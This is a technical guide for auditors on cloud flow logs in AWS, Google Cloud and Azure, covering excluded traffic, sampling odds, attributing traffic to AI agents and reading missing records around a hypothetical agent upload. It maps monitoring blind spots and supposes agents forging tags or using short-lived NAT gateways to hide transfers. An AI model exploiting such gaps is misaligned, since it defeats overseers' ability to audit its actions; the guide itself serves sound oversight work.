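Limiting what the credentials allow is easier than watching who reads them. A machine with no role gets no role credentials from the metadata service, and credentials for a role that can read only one S3 folder are of limited use to anyone who obtains them.

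### Google Cloud and Azure on lookups and metadata

In its description of VPC Flow Logs, Google Cloud doesn't say whether they record metadata requests or DNS lookups to its built-in resolver. The logs sample UDP and TCP, the protocols these requests use, but that doesn't show that the requests are recorded, because AWS also logs both protocols and still excludes traffic for particular services.

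Microsoft also mentions neither. Its statement that virtual network flow logs "record all IP flows going through a virtual network" is too broad to rely on as evidence that both are recorded, because Microsoft elsewhere excludes ping, which is IP traffic.

According to Microsoft's *Azure IP address 168.63.129.16 overview*, network security groups don't apply to DNS lookups sent to Azure's built-in resolver at that address unless a rule targets them with the label `AzurePlatformDNS`. A rule that denies all outgoing traffic may therefore leave lookups working. This exemption concerns only firewall rules, so it doesn't show whether a flow log would record the lookups.

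Customers can test this by sending a known number of DNS lookups and metadata requests from a logged machine, then searching its flow logs for the destination addresses. Azure uses 168.63.129.16 for lookups and 169.254.169.254 for metadata, while Google Cloud uses 169.254.169.254 for both.

The test needs more packets on Google Cloud because of sampling. At the 0.13 percent rate estimated earlier for the busiest hosts, the test would need about 3,500 packets for a 99 percent chance of sampling at least one. Finding such traffic in the log would show that the log can include it, but not finding any would be less conclusive. The provider could also change undocumented behaviour at any time.

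Both clouds have separate DNS logs. Google Cloud's are off by default on each network, according to Datadog, and omit cached answers and queries sent directly to outside resolvers. Cloudaware, a cloud management company, gives commands that list each network with its DNS logging setting, which makes it quick to find networks without DNS logging.

*DNS flow trace logs in Azure Firewall are now generally available* (surenjamiyanaa, 2025) describes one source of DNS lookup records on Azure, a log that includes the domain, the response code and the addresses involved. Azure Firewall produces this log when it acts as a DNS proxy, so lookups that bypass the firewall won't appear.

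### AWS's other eight exclusions

| Traffic | What it does | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Time Sync Service, 169.254.169.123 | Keeps the machine's clock accurate | The machine's system log |
| DHCP | Gives the machine its address and network settings | AWS's information about the network interface |
| Windows activation | Confirms a Windows licence with Amazon | The machine's system log |
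| Default router address | Carries messages meant for the VPC's router itself | Host-level monitoring |
| ARP | Finds the hardware address that belongs to a local IP address | Host-level monitoring |
| Mirrored source traffic | Copies packets to another machine for inspection | The machine that receives the copies |
| Endpoint interface to Network Load Balancer | Covers the middle of a private connection to a service | The agent's interface and the service's own logs |
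| Short-lived regional NAT gateway | Gives machines brief access to the internet | The agent's interface and CloudTrail |

The operating system handles the first three with little or no involvement from an agent. Time traffic can matter in an investigation because the agent's own log uses the machine's clock. If the clock was wrong, the times in the two logs will disagree, and the flow log won't show whether the machine was contacting Amazon's time service. Traffic to a public time server isn't on the list, so it should be recorded.

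The router exclusion covers only packets addressed to the router, such as a ping to 10.0.0.1. The upload passes through the router but is addressed to 203.0.113.5, so AWS logs it.

ARP messages aren't IP packets and don't have ports, so they wouldn't fit the five-tuple. An agent exploring the local network may generate many of them. If it then tries to connect to the machines it finds, those attempts can leave flow records.

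AWS's wording on mirrored traffic is ambiguous. Traffic mirroring copies packets from one network interface and sends the copies to another. In its list of flow log limitations, AWS says that flow logs omit "source traffic" and that customers will see only the traffic at the target. "Source traffic" probably means the copies as they leave, because otherwise turning on mirroring would remove a machine's ordinary traffic from the flow log. On its mirroring page, AWS says simply that flow logs don't capture mirrored traffic. Anyone planning to use both may want to check that a mirrored machine still produces normal records.

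The load balancer exclusion applies to private connections between VPCs. A company can offer a service, such as a database or an internal API, behind a Network Load Balancer, which distributes connections among several machines. A customer reaches the service through an endpoint, a network interface in the customer's own VPC. The log for the agent's interface should include the agent's connection to the endpoint, but flow logs don't record the traffic from the endpoint to the load balancer. The customer can see that the agent used the service and roughly how much data it sent, but has to ask the company that runs the service which machine handled the request or what the request was.

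The last exclusion covers regional NAT gateways that someone deletes within a few minutes of creating them. They are quick to set up, partly because they need no public subnet, as AWS (2025) explained when it introduced them. A customer who logs only the gateway could miss an upload sent through one. A log on the agent's machine should still record the upload, and CloudTrail should show who created and deleted the gateway. An agent with permission to manage gateways could create and delete one itself, so most agents shouldn't have that permission.

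### What packet mirroring adds and leaves out

Traffic mirroring copies whole packets instead of summarizing them, so it gives an auditor far more detail than flow logs, including the names in unencrypted DNS lookups if the mirror captures them. But it has many of the same gaps. According to AWS's *Traffic Mirroring limitations*, it can't copy ARP, DHCP, metadata, NTP (the protocol for setting clocks) or Windows activation traffic.

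Traffic mirroring excludes all NTP traffic, while flow logs exclude only traffic to Amazon's own time service. A request to a public time server might therefore appear in the flow log but not in the mirrored packets. DNS isn't on the mirroring exclusion list, so mirroring may capture lookups to Amazon's resolver that flow logs miss. AWS doesn't confirm this on that page, so it would be worth testing.

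For the metadata service, neither tool helps. An auditor who has every packet AWS can copy still won't see the machine collect its credentials.

Mirroring also loses packets under load. The copies count towards the machine's bandwidth, so a machine that receives 1 gigabit a second and sends 1 gigabit a second has to handle 4 gigabits a second when both are mirrored. When traffic exceeds the machine's limits, AWS drops the copies before the originals. If the packets are small, this may happen at lower traffic rates. The 12 MB upload averages about 2.5 megabits a second, so copying it wouldn't strain an otherwise quiet machine. On a machine already close to its limit, copies of the upload could be missing even though the upload succeeded.

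AWS truncates the copies of large packets, because mirroring adds 54 bytes of headers to each copy. If the copies go to a single machine that accepts packets of up to 9,001 bytes, any original larger than 8,947 bytes is copied only in part. This doesn't affect the upload's 1,500-byte packets, but it could affect transfers between machines inside a VPC. AWS doesn't support mirroring in subnets that use only IPv6.

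AWS lets customers mirror traffic (copy its packets) from an interface that an AWS service created for them only if it belongs to the database service RDS or the caching service ElastiCache. This probably excludes the interfaces that Amazon Bedrock AgentCore creates for hosted agents. If so, customers can log those interfaces' flows but can't copy their packets.

Even a complete copy of the upload wouldn't let the auditor read the file, because the agent encrypted the connection and mirroring copies the encrypted bytes.

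### Google Cloud's documented gaps

VPC Flow Logs samples six kinds of traffic: TCP, UDP, ICMP (which includes ping), ESP, GRE and RDMA. ESP carries encrypted packets in many VPNs, and GRE wraps one packet inside another to send it through a tunnel. RDMA moves data directly between the memory of two machines, mainly in large computing clusters. For RoCE, a type of RDMA, the logs include only outbound traffic, so an auditor needs logs from both machines to see both directions.

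Other protocols, such as the SCTP used in telephone networks, aren't on the list. Web requests, database queries and SSH all use TCP or UDP, so this gap affects few agents. It could matter if a program deliberately used an unusual protocol. The simplest fix is a firewall rule that permits only the protocols the agent needs.

The ordinary records also omit incoming packets that a firewall rule denies, though Google Cloud now reports these in its drop records. For packets denied before August 2026, an auditor needs the firewall log. Google Cloud's *VPC firewall rules logging overview* says that a blocked attempt produces a log entry every five seconds while packets keep arriving. A permitted connection produces one entry, however long it lasts.

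Firewall logging turned on during an incident may miss connections that are already active. Google Cloud logs such a connection only if it is idle for at least ten minutes and then resumes, so an upload already in progress could finish without a log entry.

Containers create a larger gap. Google Kubernetes Engine runs containers in pods, on machines called nodes, and the flow log samples traffic as it enters or leaves a node. In Google Cloud's example, a request from one pod to another produces two records, one from each end, if the pods are on different nodes, but none if they are on the same node.

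Kubernetes normally chooses which node each pod runs on and may move a pod's work to another node after a restart. If an agent in one pod regularly queries a database in another, the log could contain all its queries on Monday, when the pods are on different nodes, and none on Tuesday, when they share a node, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. Turning on a cluster setting called intranode visibility adds traffic within a node to the log.

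That setting doesn't help with traffic between programs inside a single pod or virtual machine. If an agent calls a tool server or queries a database on its own machine, the traffic never crosses the network interface where the provider collects flow records. This is true on all three clouds, so recording that traffic requires host-level monitoring or the tool's own log.

Google Cloud doesn't support flow logs on proxy-only subnets either. These subnets have no virtual machines, only the proxies that some load balancers use to receive and forward requests. When an agent's machine sends a request through such a load balancer, flow logs still record the traffic leaving that machine, with the load balancer as the destination. To trace the request further, an auditor needs logs from the load balancer or from the machine that answered.

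### Azure's current and older formats

Microsoft documents some gaps for both of Azure's flow log formats and others only for the older one. If an investigation spans the change from one format to the other, the same activity could be recorded in one month but not in another.

| Traffic or service | Current format | Older format |
|---|---|---|
| Ping and other ICMP | Not logged | Not logged |
| ESP and AH, two VPN protocols | No documented exclusion | Not logged |
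| Private endpoints | Logged only at the source machine | Logged only at the source machine |
| Outgoing traffic through an ExpressRoute gateway | Not logged at the gateway's subnet | May be missing at the gateway's subnet |
| Apps in an App Service plan | Not supported | Not supported |
| Azure Application Gateway, version 2 | Supported | Not supported |
| Some virtual machine sizes | No documented exclusion | Not supported |

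Microsoft states in an FAQ for Azure's Chinese regions that neither format supports ICMP. AWS and Google Cloud both log pings. If an agent pings every address in a subnet to find machines, the flow log could show the scan on those two clouds but not on Azure. Any TCP connections that followed should appear on all three.

The same page says the older format excludes ESP and AH, but it doesn't mention the current format. When VPN software wraps ESP inside UDP, as it often does to get through NAT gateways, the outer UDP traffic might still appear in the logs.

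A private endpoint gives an Azure service, such as a storage account, a private address in the customer's network. Microsoft says flow logs can't record traffic at the endpoint. If an agent on a virtual machine sends 12 MB to a storage account through the endpoint, the log on the machine's side shows the transfer, but there may be no record if the sender isn't a virtual machine.

*Virtual Network Flow Logs not saving to Storage Account* (Crofton, 2025) describes an automated workflow that called a key vault, a storage account and an OpenAI service through private endpoints. The calls worked and Azure accepted the flow log settings, but no log files appeared. A Microsoft moderator replied that Azure could capture flows only at virtual machines and groups of them called scale sets. An auditor who found no logs might have concluded that the workflow had made no calls.

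The service at the other end may have a better record of the traffic. In *Monitoring traffic to and from private endpoints*, a discussion started by barry960 (2024), another user suggested turning on the service's own diagnostic logs. For a storage account, these can show individual requests, which give an auditor more detail than a byte count would.

ExpressRoute is a private connection between Azure and a customer's own offices or data centres. If a customer logs only the subnet of the gateway that handles this connection, the log omits outgoing traffic from virtual machines. It also misses traffic that bypasses the gateway through an option called FastPath. Microsoft recommends logging the virtual machine's own subnet or interface instead. Microsoft's *Azure ExpressRoute Traffic Collector* describes another source of logs, which samples flows on the ExpressRoute circuit. Like Google Cloud's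 flow logs, these samples could miss a short transfer.

It is harder to establish which Azure services lack support. In February 2025, the moderator who answered Crofton said that neither format supported Azure Container Instances, Logic Apps, Functions, App Service, DNS Private Resolver or the managed MariaDB, MySQL and PostgreSQL databases. A few months earlier, a moderator had told Justin_MSCloud (2024), in *Virtual Network Flow logs for Azure SQL Managed Instance Virtual Network*, that Azure SQL Managed Instance wasn't supported either.

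Some of this may be out of date. The 2025 list also included version 2 of Application Gateway, which distributes web traffic, but Microsoft's current documentation says the newer logs support Application Gateway. They also support API Management and VPN gateways, which the older logs didn't. The current documentation still lists apps in an App Service plan as unsupported.

Lack of flow log support is less of a problem in the service an agent connects to than in the one it runs on. When an agent on a virtual machine queries a managed PostgreSQL database, the machine's network interface should still record the connection. If the agent runs in Azure Functions, and Functions still lacks support, there will be no such record. Agents can also run entirely outside the customer's network, where the customer's flow logs wouldn't cover them.

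## Which agents' traffic reaches the log, and can it be tied to one agent?

A flow log includes an agent's traffic only if that traffic crosses the customer's own virtual network, and many hosted agents don't use that network unless the customer configures them to. The table shows whether the customer's log would include the 12 MB upload to 203.0.113.5, assuming the customer has turned on flow logging wherever possible.

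| Where the agent runs | Is the upload in the customer's flow log? |
|---|---|
| A virtual machine, or a container on one | Yes |
| AWS Lambda, by default | No |
| AWS Lambda, attached to a VPC | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, public mode (the default) | No |
| AgentCore, VPC mode or Instances | Yes |
| Google Cloud Run, by default | No |
| Cloud Run with Direct VPC egress, default routing | No |
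| Cloud Run with Direct VPC egress, all traffic | Yes, if Google Cloud samples it |
| Azure Functions, Consumption plan | No |
| Azure Container Apps, by default | No |
| Container Apps or Foundry agents in the customer's virtual network | Unclear |
| A model company's own servers | No |

Virtual machines are the simplest case because the upload has to leave through the machine's interface. For the other rows, an auditor should check the settings before concluding anything from a missing record.

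### Code that runs on demand

AWS Lambda runs a customer's code on demand, with no machine for the customer to manage. According to an answer on AWS re:Post, AWS's support forum, Lambda functions run in a VPC that the Lambda service owns. To monitor a function's traffic, AWS advises customers to attach the function to their own VPC and turn on flow logs. An attached function can reach only private resources by default, so the upload would also need a NAT gateway.

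On Google's equivalent, Cloud Run, a customer can connect an agent to a VPC and still have no log of the upload. Google Cloud logs Cloud Run traffic only from resources with Direct VPC egress, which sends outgoing traffic into the customer's network. Google Cloud's *Direct VPC with a VPC network* describes two routing settings. With `private-ranges-only`, the default, only traffic to internal addresses goes through the VPC, so the log could show the agent reading from an internal database but not the upload that followed. With `all-traffic`, all outgoing traffic goes through the VPC, and the customer has to set up Cloud NAT for the agent to reach the internet.

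Direct VPC egress doesn't support packet mirroring or firewall rules logging, so neither can fill gaps in the flow log.

### AgentCore's three arrangements

By default, an AgentCore agent runs in public mode, on a network that AWS manages. Jinno (2026), in *I confirmed the behavior of ENIs when running Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime*, notes that this mode creates nothing in the customer's VPC. In VPC mode, the agent's traffic goes through a network interface in the customer's VPC. The agent can't reach the internet until the customer adds a NAT gateway, so the upload would appear at both the agent's interface and the gateway.

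Even when an agent runs in VPC mode, the customer's flow log can miss some of its activity. AgentCore's code interpreter and browser have their own network settings, so an agent in VPC mode could presumably use a browser in public mode, and none of the browser's traffic would appear in the log.

The agent's answers may also be missing from the log. AWS says an agent's security group needs no inbound rule for a database connection, because the runtime "only initiates outbound connections". Requests to the agent and its answers therefore seem to travel through AWS's service instead of the customer's interface. If the agent returned the 12 MB file in an answer, the interface's log would probably not record the transfer.

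The third arrangement, Instances, became generally available on 7 August 2026. AgentCore starts and operates an EC2 virtual machine in the customer's account for each session, which is a continuing piece of work identified by an ID that the caller supplies. The customer has fewer permissions on this machine than on a standard EC2 machine. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* says customers can audit these machines with VPC Flow Logs.

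Several agents can share one of these machines, and the data they exchange within it never reaches the network. Kamino (2026), in *AgentCore Runtime Instances have been released!*, ran two agents in one session. The first wrote a haiku to a shared disk, and the second read and reviewed it. Both reported the same host name. A flow log could include each agent's calls to the language model, but it would not show that one agent had read the other's file.

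### Azure's agent services

On some Azure services, the upload doesn't appear in the log. Microsoft says Container Apps, its service for running containers, uses Azure's own network unless the customer supplies one. Microsoft also says Azure Functions on the Consumption plan can't send outgoing traffic through a customer's virtual network.

The answer is less clear for Foundry Agent Service. Microsoft's *Deep dive into Foundry Agent Service networking* describes two kinds of agent. A hosted agent is the customer's own container, running in a small virtual machine with its own interface in the customer's network. A prompt agent consists only of configuration and runs on Microsoft's computers. Both make tool calls through a data proxy, a relay in the customer's subnet.

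So the traffic crosses the customer's network, but flow logs may not record it. The customer has to delegate the subnet, or hand it over to the service, and the moderator who answered Justin_MSCloud listed services that join a network this way and said flow logs didn't support them. The list Crofton received included neither Container Apps nor Foundry, but the same answer limited flow logging to virtual machines and scale sets. However, an answer on Microsoft Q&A recommends flow logs for following a container app's traffic.

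A customer can settle this by having a test agent upload a file of known size and looking for the transfer in the log. The Q&A answer also suggests routing the subnet's outgoing traffic through a firewall, which can keep its own log.

Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in customers' cloud systems, is an example of an agent that Microsoft runs itself. By default it can reach any internet address without using the customer's network. Microsoft's *Network Controls* describes an optional virtual network mode, which moves only some of the traffic:

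| Traffic | Route in virtual network mode |
|---|---|
| The customer's databases, internal services and offices | The customer's virtual network |
| The language model, orchestration and telemetry | Microsoft's network |
| Connectors to other products | The public internet |
| Software packages, code repositories and remote tool servers | The customer's network or Microsoft's, depending on settings |
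| Extra host names that an administrator lists | Microsoft's network |

If an administrator had listed `files.example.com`, the upload would bypass the customer's network and its logs. The service's network audit page shows the host, method and path of outgoing requests, which is more than a flow record contains. But Microsoft says the page isn't a complete record and doesn't include every connector or platform event.

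### Agents that a model company runs

When a model company runs both the agent and its tools on its own servers, the customer has no flow log of the agent's activity. The company may keep network logs, but the customer would have to ask for them.

The customer's log records such an agent's connections only when they reach something in the customer's network. If the agent queried a database there, the record would show an inbound connection from one of the company's public addresses, which other customers' agents might also use.

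An agent on the customer's own machine can have the same problem if the model company runs one of its tools. If a web search tool runs on the model company's servers, for example, the flow log would include the call to the model's API but none of the tool's traffic to websites.

### One address, many agents

When the upload is in the log, the auditor still has to work out which agent made it. A flow record identifies a network interface and an address. None of the three formats has a field for the process, the agent's session or the user who gave the instruction.

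On AgentCore, agents with the same subnet and security group share interfaces. Jinno tested this in April 2026 by deploying ten agents across two subnets, and AWS created only two interfaces, one in each. Jinno then made 2,148 calls to the agents in about two minutes. 768 calls succeeded, and the rest exceeded an account limit. Each call had its own session, which AWS runs in a separate small virtual machine, but there were still only two interfaces, with the same addresses.

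An interface may also remain for up to eight hours after the customer deletes an agent, so its presence at 12:03 doesn't show that a particular agent still existed then.

The interface can also carry traffic that no agent requested. AgentCore periodically downloads a fresh copy of the container image for each agent that uses one. Part of that download comes from S3, so a large transfer from S3 isn't necessarily an agent fetching a file.

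Lambda functions can share interfaces in the same way. Since December 2021, according to AWS (2021), CloudTrail's data events have included the interface that a function used, so a customer can match functions to interfaces. If two functions were using the same interface at the same time, the traffic could still have come from either. AWS re:Post recommends Lambda ENI Finder, which lists the functions that use a given interface. The tool is probably most useful before anyone changes or deletes those functions.

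On Foundry, the address depends on how the agent sends the file. If a hosted agent's own code opens the connection, the traffic leaves from that agent's address. If the agent uses a tool, the traffic leaves through the project's data proxy, which also serves the project's other agents. In one of Microsoft's capacity examples, ten lightly used projects use about one address between them, so an address might not even identify the project.

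### Container fields on AWS

Amazon's Elastic Container Service (ECS) groups containers into tasks. If each agent runs as its own task, the `ecs-task-id` field in version 7 of AWS's flow logs separates one agent's traffic from another's. AWS's *Introducing VPC Flow Logs for Elastic Container Services* includes a sample record with a task ID, a cluster called "DEMOGO-ECS" and a service called "cats".

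The `ecs-container-id` and `ecs-second-container-id` fields list the first two containers in the task, not the one that sent the traffic. If an agent runs in one container and its browser in another, every record from that task should have both IDs. A third container has no field, and a stopped container may still appear while the task is running.

AWS also documents these limits:

- The fields work only for tasks in a network mode called `awsvpc`, which gives each task its own interface.
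- If another AWS account owns the task, the fields contain only dashes, even when the traffic itself is in the log.
- AWS gets the traffic data and the task information from different sources and fills in the fields once it has both. An upload in the first moments of a new task might therefore lack a task ID.

### Tags and next hops

Tags are labels that customers attach to their resources, such as `agent=research`. The version 11 fields copy them into flow records. AWS re:Post's *How do I use VPC Flow Logs tag and next-hop fields* shows a record with a machine's name, `flowlogs%2Dtest%2Dinstance`, and its environment, `production`. AWS encodes special characters, so `%2D` is a hyphen. A log can include up to two tags each for the machine, the interface and the Auto Scaling group, which is a set of machines that AWS expands or shrinks automatically.

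AWS warns that tags may be missing or wrong for the first hour after the customer creates the flow log. If the customer created the log at 11:30, the tags on the 12:03 upload would be unreliable, even if the agent had been running for weeks. In a month-old log, a new agent's tags should be accurate to within a minute. Changing a resource's tags several times within one second can leave old values in the log for up to an hour.

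Tags are also less reliable if agents can edit them. An agent could give its machine another agent's label before uploading a file, so an auditor should check CloudTrail for tag changes.

The next-hop fields identify the next network interface on the route. In the sample, a machine at 10.50.2.131 pings 8.8.8.8, and the record gives the type `nat_gateway` and the gateway's interface ID. An auditor can use these to find which gateway's records to check for the rest of the journey, but they don't help identify the agent. The fields are blank when the next hop has no interface, as with an internet gateway, and for traffic between regions. If another account owns the next interface, only its Availability Zone appears.

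### Names on Google Cloud

A flow record for a container in Google Kubernetes Engine can include the cluster, the pod, and the workload that controls the pod. If each agent has its own pod, these fields are enough to tell agents apart in traffic inside the network.

Records of internet traffic normally lack the pod labels. Google Cloud explains that software on the node, called the masquerade agent, replaces the pod's address with the node's before the packet reaches VPC Flow Logs. If three agents run in three pods on one node, the upload's record would have the node's address but no pod name.

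Customers can change this by adding internet destinations to the `nonMasqueradeCIDRs` setting. The node does not replace the pod's source address on packets sent to destinations in this list. The pod's private address must then be translated elsewhere before the packet reaches the internet, and Google Cloud suggests using Cloud NAT.

Records for Cloud Run include the name of the service, job or worker pool, which helps because the IP addresses are temporary and several services can use the same subnet. They don't include the revision, meaning the deployed version. If a customer is gradually replacing one version of an agent with another, the log won't show which version made a particular upload.

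### Three agents and one upload

Suppose three agents, for invoices, research and customer support, run on AgentCore in VPC mode with the same subnet and security group. One of them makes the upload. The record has the shared interface's address, 10.0.1.5, and the usual 12.5 million bytes to 203.0.113.5. AWS's optional fields should look like this:

| Field | Likely value | Why it doesn't identify the agent |
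|---|---|---|
| `instance-id` | - | The interface doesn't belong to one of the customer's own machines |
| `ecs-task-id` | - | The agents don't run as the customer's ECS tasks |
| `interface-tag` | One label, or a dash | All three agents share the interface |
| `next-hop-interface-type` | `nat_gateway` | All three agents use the same gateway |

The record covers a single connection, so all 12.5 million bytes came from one agent. It does not identify the agent or the session, or show whether the agent's own code or another program opened the connection.

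The source port may not identify the agent either, even if the agent's own log includes it. Two of the small virtual machines behind the interface could both choose port 49312 for the same server, so AWS probably rewrites port numbers to distinguish their connections.

CloudTrail can help narrow down which agent made the upload. It records the caller and session ID for calls to an agent, so an auditor can look for agents that were active at 12:03. According to AWS's *Instances*, sessions in AgentCore's small virtual machines can last up to eight hours, so the search has to go back to about 04:03. If two agents had open sessions, the auditor would need to match the time of the upload with the agents' own logs.

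A better solution is to give each agent its own security group in advance. When Jinno moved one of the ten agents to a second security group, AWS created two new interfaces for it, separate from the two that the other nine shared. By the same pattern, three agents in two subnets, each with its own security group, would have six interfaces, and the interface ID in the upload's record would identify the agent. The customer should keep a list of which interface belonged to which agent, because AWS eventually removes the interfaces of deleted agents.

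Other arrangements can narrow it down further:

| Arrangement | What the record identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents, one security group | The group of agents | The agent, session and program |
| One security group per agent | The agent | The session and program |
| One ECS task per agent | The task | The container and program |
| Instances, with one agent in each session | The agent and session | The program |

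Separate security groups can't distinguish two sessions of the same agent. AWS's *Network architecture*, which describes a sample platform for coding agents, notes that AgentCore Runtime has no network configuration for individual sessions. Instances avoids this limit by giving each session its own machine, but in Kamino's test the first call took 68 seconds, mostly to start the machine, and the second took 8.5 seconds.

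A session on Instances can also use more than one machine. When Kamino stopped and resumed a session, the host name changed from `ip-172-31-3-249` to `ip-172-31-15-99`. An auditor who searched for only the first address would miss the session's traffic after it resumed. EC2's lists hide these machines by default, so the customer may need to change a visibility setting to find them.

A session ID doesn't identify the user. AgentCore checks the ID's format but not whether it belongs to the caller. If a company's application calls the agents for all its users through one AWS identity, CloudTrail records that identity for every call, and only the application's own records can link a session to a person.

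## If there is no record, did nothing happen?

Suppose an auditor searches the flow log for the 12 MB upload and finds no traffic to 203.0.113.5 around 12:03. The agent may never have made the upload, or the record may be missing. None of the providers excludes ordinary TCP connections by design, and waiting a day should rule out late delivery. That leaves lost records, sampling, the customer's settings, expiry and deletion as possible explanations for a missing record.

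### Silence and loss on AWS

On AWS, a quiet minute and a lost minute look different if the log includes the `log-status` field. These invented lines follow AWS's format and cover the minute of the upload:

```
2 123456789010 eni-1111aaaa2222bbbb3 - - - - - - - 1796126580 1796126640 - NODATA
2 123456789010 eni-1111aaaa2222bbbb3 - - - - - - - 1796126580 1796126640 - SKIPDATA
```

In AWS flow logs, NODATA means the network interface had no traffic during that minute. SKIPDATA means some records were lost, which AWS says may result from an internal error or a capacity limit. According to AWS, one SKIPDATA line can represent many lost flows. The line doesn't include a count, and an upload made during that minute could be one of those flows.

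Both lines have dashes where the addresses would be, so a search for 203.0.113.5 or 10.0.1.5 never returns a SKIPDATA line. An auditor has to search for gaps by interface ID. AWS's *Troubleshoot VPC Flow Logs* includes a query that counts each interface's lines by status.

| Lines for the interface around 12:03 | What they imply about the missing upload |
|---|---|
| OK lines for other traffic, no SKIPDATA | It probably didn't pass through this interface |
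| NODATA | It probably didn't pass through this interface, and neither did anything else that AWS logs |
| SKIPDATA, with or without OK lines | Nothing, because AWS may have lost the record |
| No lines at all | Nothing, because logging may have been off or failing |

Recorded times can be a minute out, so the auditor should also check the lines just before and after.

Some logs lack these warnings. If a custom format omits `log-status`, readers can't tell an interval with no traffic from one whose records were lost. According to AWS, logs for VPC Block Public Access, the setting that closes a VPC to the internet, contain no skip records, so if AWS loses the record of a blocked attempt, the log doesn't show the loss.

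The bill provides another check. When AWS skips records, its Cost Explorer tool reports more flow logs than AWS published.

If the log has no lines for a period, AWS may have failed to deliver them. The flow log's status can show "Rate limited" when an interface produces more records than AWS can publish in the time, or "Access error" when AWS lacks permission to write to the destination. According to AWS, even a flow log with the status "Active" can have no files or log streams, either because AWS is still setting it up, which can take ten minutes or more, or because AWS hasn't recorded any traffic yet.

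### The chance that Google Cloud misses a connection

Google Cloud documents no equivalent of NODATA or SKIPDATA, and its sampling can miss a connection even when logging works correctly. Anyone who knows the sampling rates can calculate the chance of a miss, assuming Google Cloud samples each packet independently.

Let n be the number of packets a connection sends in one direction during one aggregation interval. Let p be the primary sampling rate and s the secondary rate.

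1. Google Cloud skips any one packet with probability 1 − p, so it skips all n with probability (1 − p)^n.
2. It samples at least one packet, and so creates a log entry, with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.
3. Secondary sampling keeps that entry with probability s, so the log has a record with probability s(1 − (1 − p)^n).

The chance of no record is what remains:

```
chance of no record = 1 − s(1 − (1 − p)^n)
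```

In a short exchange with a web service, the agent's machine might send 20 packets, enough for up to about 28 KB of content. The secondary sampling rate in this example is 50 percent, the Compute Engine API's default.

```
p = 1%:    1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.99^20) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.182 = 0.91
p = 10%:   1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.90^20) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.878 = 0.56
```

The log misses this connection 91 percent of the time at the lower primary rate and 56 percent of the time at the higher one. Both primary rates are realistic, since they are close to the rates Google Cloud's error table implies for a 90th-percentile host and a median host, respectively.

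Raising the secondary rate to 100 percent helps but can't recover packets that Google Cloud never sampled. The next table gives the chance of no record at that setting for each kind of host in the error table.

| Packets in one direction | Median host (8%) | 90th percentile (1.1%) | 99th percentile (0.33%) | 99.9th percentile (0.13%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 80% | 94% | 97% |
| 200 | Under 0.1% | 11% | 52% | 77% |
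| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 4% | 27% |
| 8,500 (the upload) | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Google Cloud would almost never miss the upload. Even on a host at the 99.9th percentile, the chance of missing it is about 1 in 60,000. But if the secondary sampling rate is 50 percent and the whole upload falls in one interval, the chance of missing it is at least 50 percent, however many packets it has. If the upload spans eight five-second entries and Google Cloud samples each one separately, the chance that it discards all eight is only 0.4 percent on a median host.

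An auditor can use these figures to judge how much weight to give a missing record. Suppose the auditor starts with a 50 percent probability that the agent made the 20-packet connection. With a secondary rate of 50 percent, finding no record lowers that probability to 48 percent when p is 1 percent, and to 36 percent when p is 10 percent. For the upload, with a secondary rate of 100 percent, the probability falls almost to zero.

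The formula covers only one direction of one connection, and replies have their own entries. If the server also sends 20 packets, and Google Cloud samples the two directions independently, the chance of no record falls from 91 to 83 percent at the lower rate. Repeated connections reduce it much further. If an agent makes a hundred such connections to the same server, the chance that none leaves a record is under 0.01 percent, even counting only outgoing packets. When there are no records, it is therefore much safer to conclude that the agent didn't contact the server regularly than that it never contacted it at all.

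### Settings that leave gaps

A record can also be missing because the customer never set up the log to capture that traffic. The table lists settings to check before treating a missing record as evidence.

| Cloud | Setting | Effect on the log |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | The flow log covers a different interface or subnet | It has no record from the agent's interface |
| AWS | The flow log covers accepted traffic only | Blocked attempts are missing |
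| AWS | The flow log covers rejected traffic only | The upload is missing |
| Google Cloud | A machine has interfaces in two subnets, and only one subnet has logging | Traffic through the other interface is missing |
| Google Cloud | A filter keeps only some entries | Everything else is missing |
| Google Cloud | The secondary rate is zero, which the Compute Engine API allows | Logging is on, but the log is empty |
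| Azure | The log omits some flow states or filters by address | Matching connections or counts are missing |
| Azure | The storage account's firewall shuts out Microsoft's own services | Azure can't write the files |

An auditor can also search in the wrong place. When several Google Cloud projects share a VPC, Google Cloud writes the records to the host project, which owns the network, so a search in the agent's project could find nothing. On Azure, customers can turn on flow logs for an interface, its subnet and the whole network at the same time. Microsoft's *Create, change, enable, disable, or delete virtual network flow logs* says the interface's log takes precedence over the subnet's, and the subnet's over the network's. If these logs are saved to different storage accounts, the agent's records may be missing from the account used for the network's log.

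The providers have tools for checking coverage. AWS's *FlowLog* lists the fields that describe a flow log, including the ID of the resource it covers and the record format. A Google Cloud command, `show-effective-flow-logs-configs`, lists every configuration that applies to a subnet, including those set for the whole network or organisation. Older tools may report coverage incorrectly because, according to Google Cloud, some rely on a field that its newer API doesn't set. Microsoft's *Secure your Azure Network Watcher deployment* recommends Azure Policy, which can find networks without flow logs and turn logging on automatically.

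These tools show today's settings, but the auditor needs the ones in force at 12:03 on 1 December. The auditor can get them from a saved copy of the settings or from the cloud's audit log.

Routine maintenance can also leave a gap in the records. When an administrator replaces an AWS flow log to change its fields, traffic may go unrecorded if the old log is deleted before the new one starts producing records.

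On Azure, changing a storage account's access keys, which work like passwords, stops virtual network flow logs, and Microsoft says administrators then have to disable the logs and enable them again. The same happens when customers rotate their own encryption keys for the account. Customers who rotate keys regularly, which is good security practice, may therefore be the most exposed. If an administrator changed the keys at 12:00 and restarted the logs at 14:00, there would be no record of the upload or any other traffic in those two hours.

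Azure can instead write the logs using a managed identity, an account that Azure looks after, which Microsoft says removes the need to embed credentials. This should prevent the problem with access keys. Customers who manage their own encryption keys still need to restart the logs each time they rotate a key.

Scripts that process Azure's flow log files can also cause missing records. Azure adds to each hour's file once a minute, and Microsoft warns that editing or overwriting the file during that hour can make all later writes to it fail. Giving analysis tools read-only access or having them work on copies avoids this.

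### Records that have expired

An empty search result can mean that the records have expired or that there was no traffic. Google Cloud Logging deletes flow logs after 30 days by default. On Azure, the customer sets a retention period in days, and a setting of zero keeps the files until someone deletes them. On AWS, retention depends on the settings of the CloudWatch log group or S3 bucket that holds the records.

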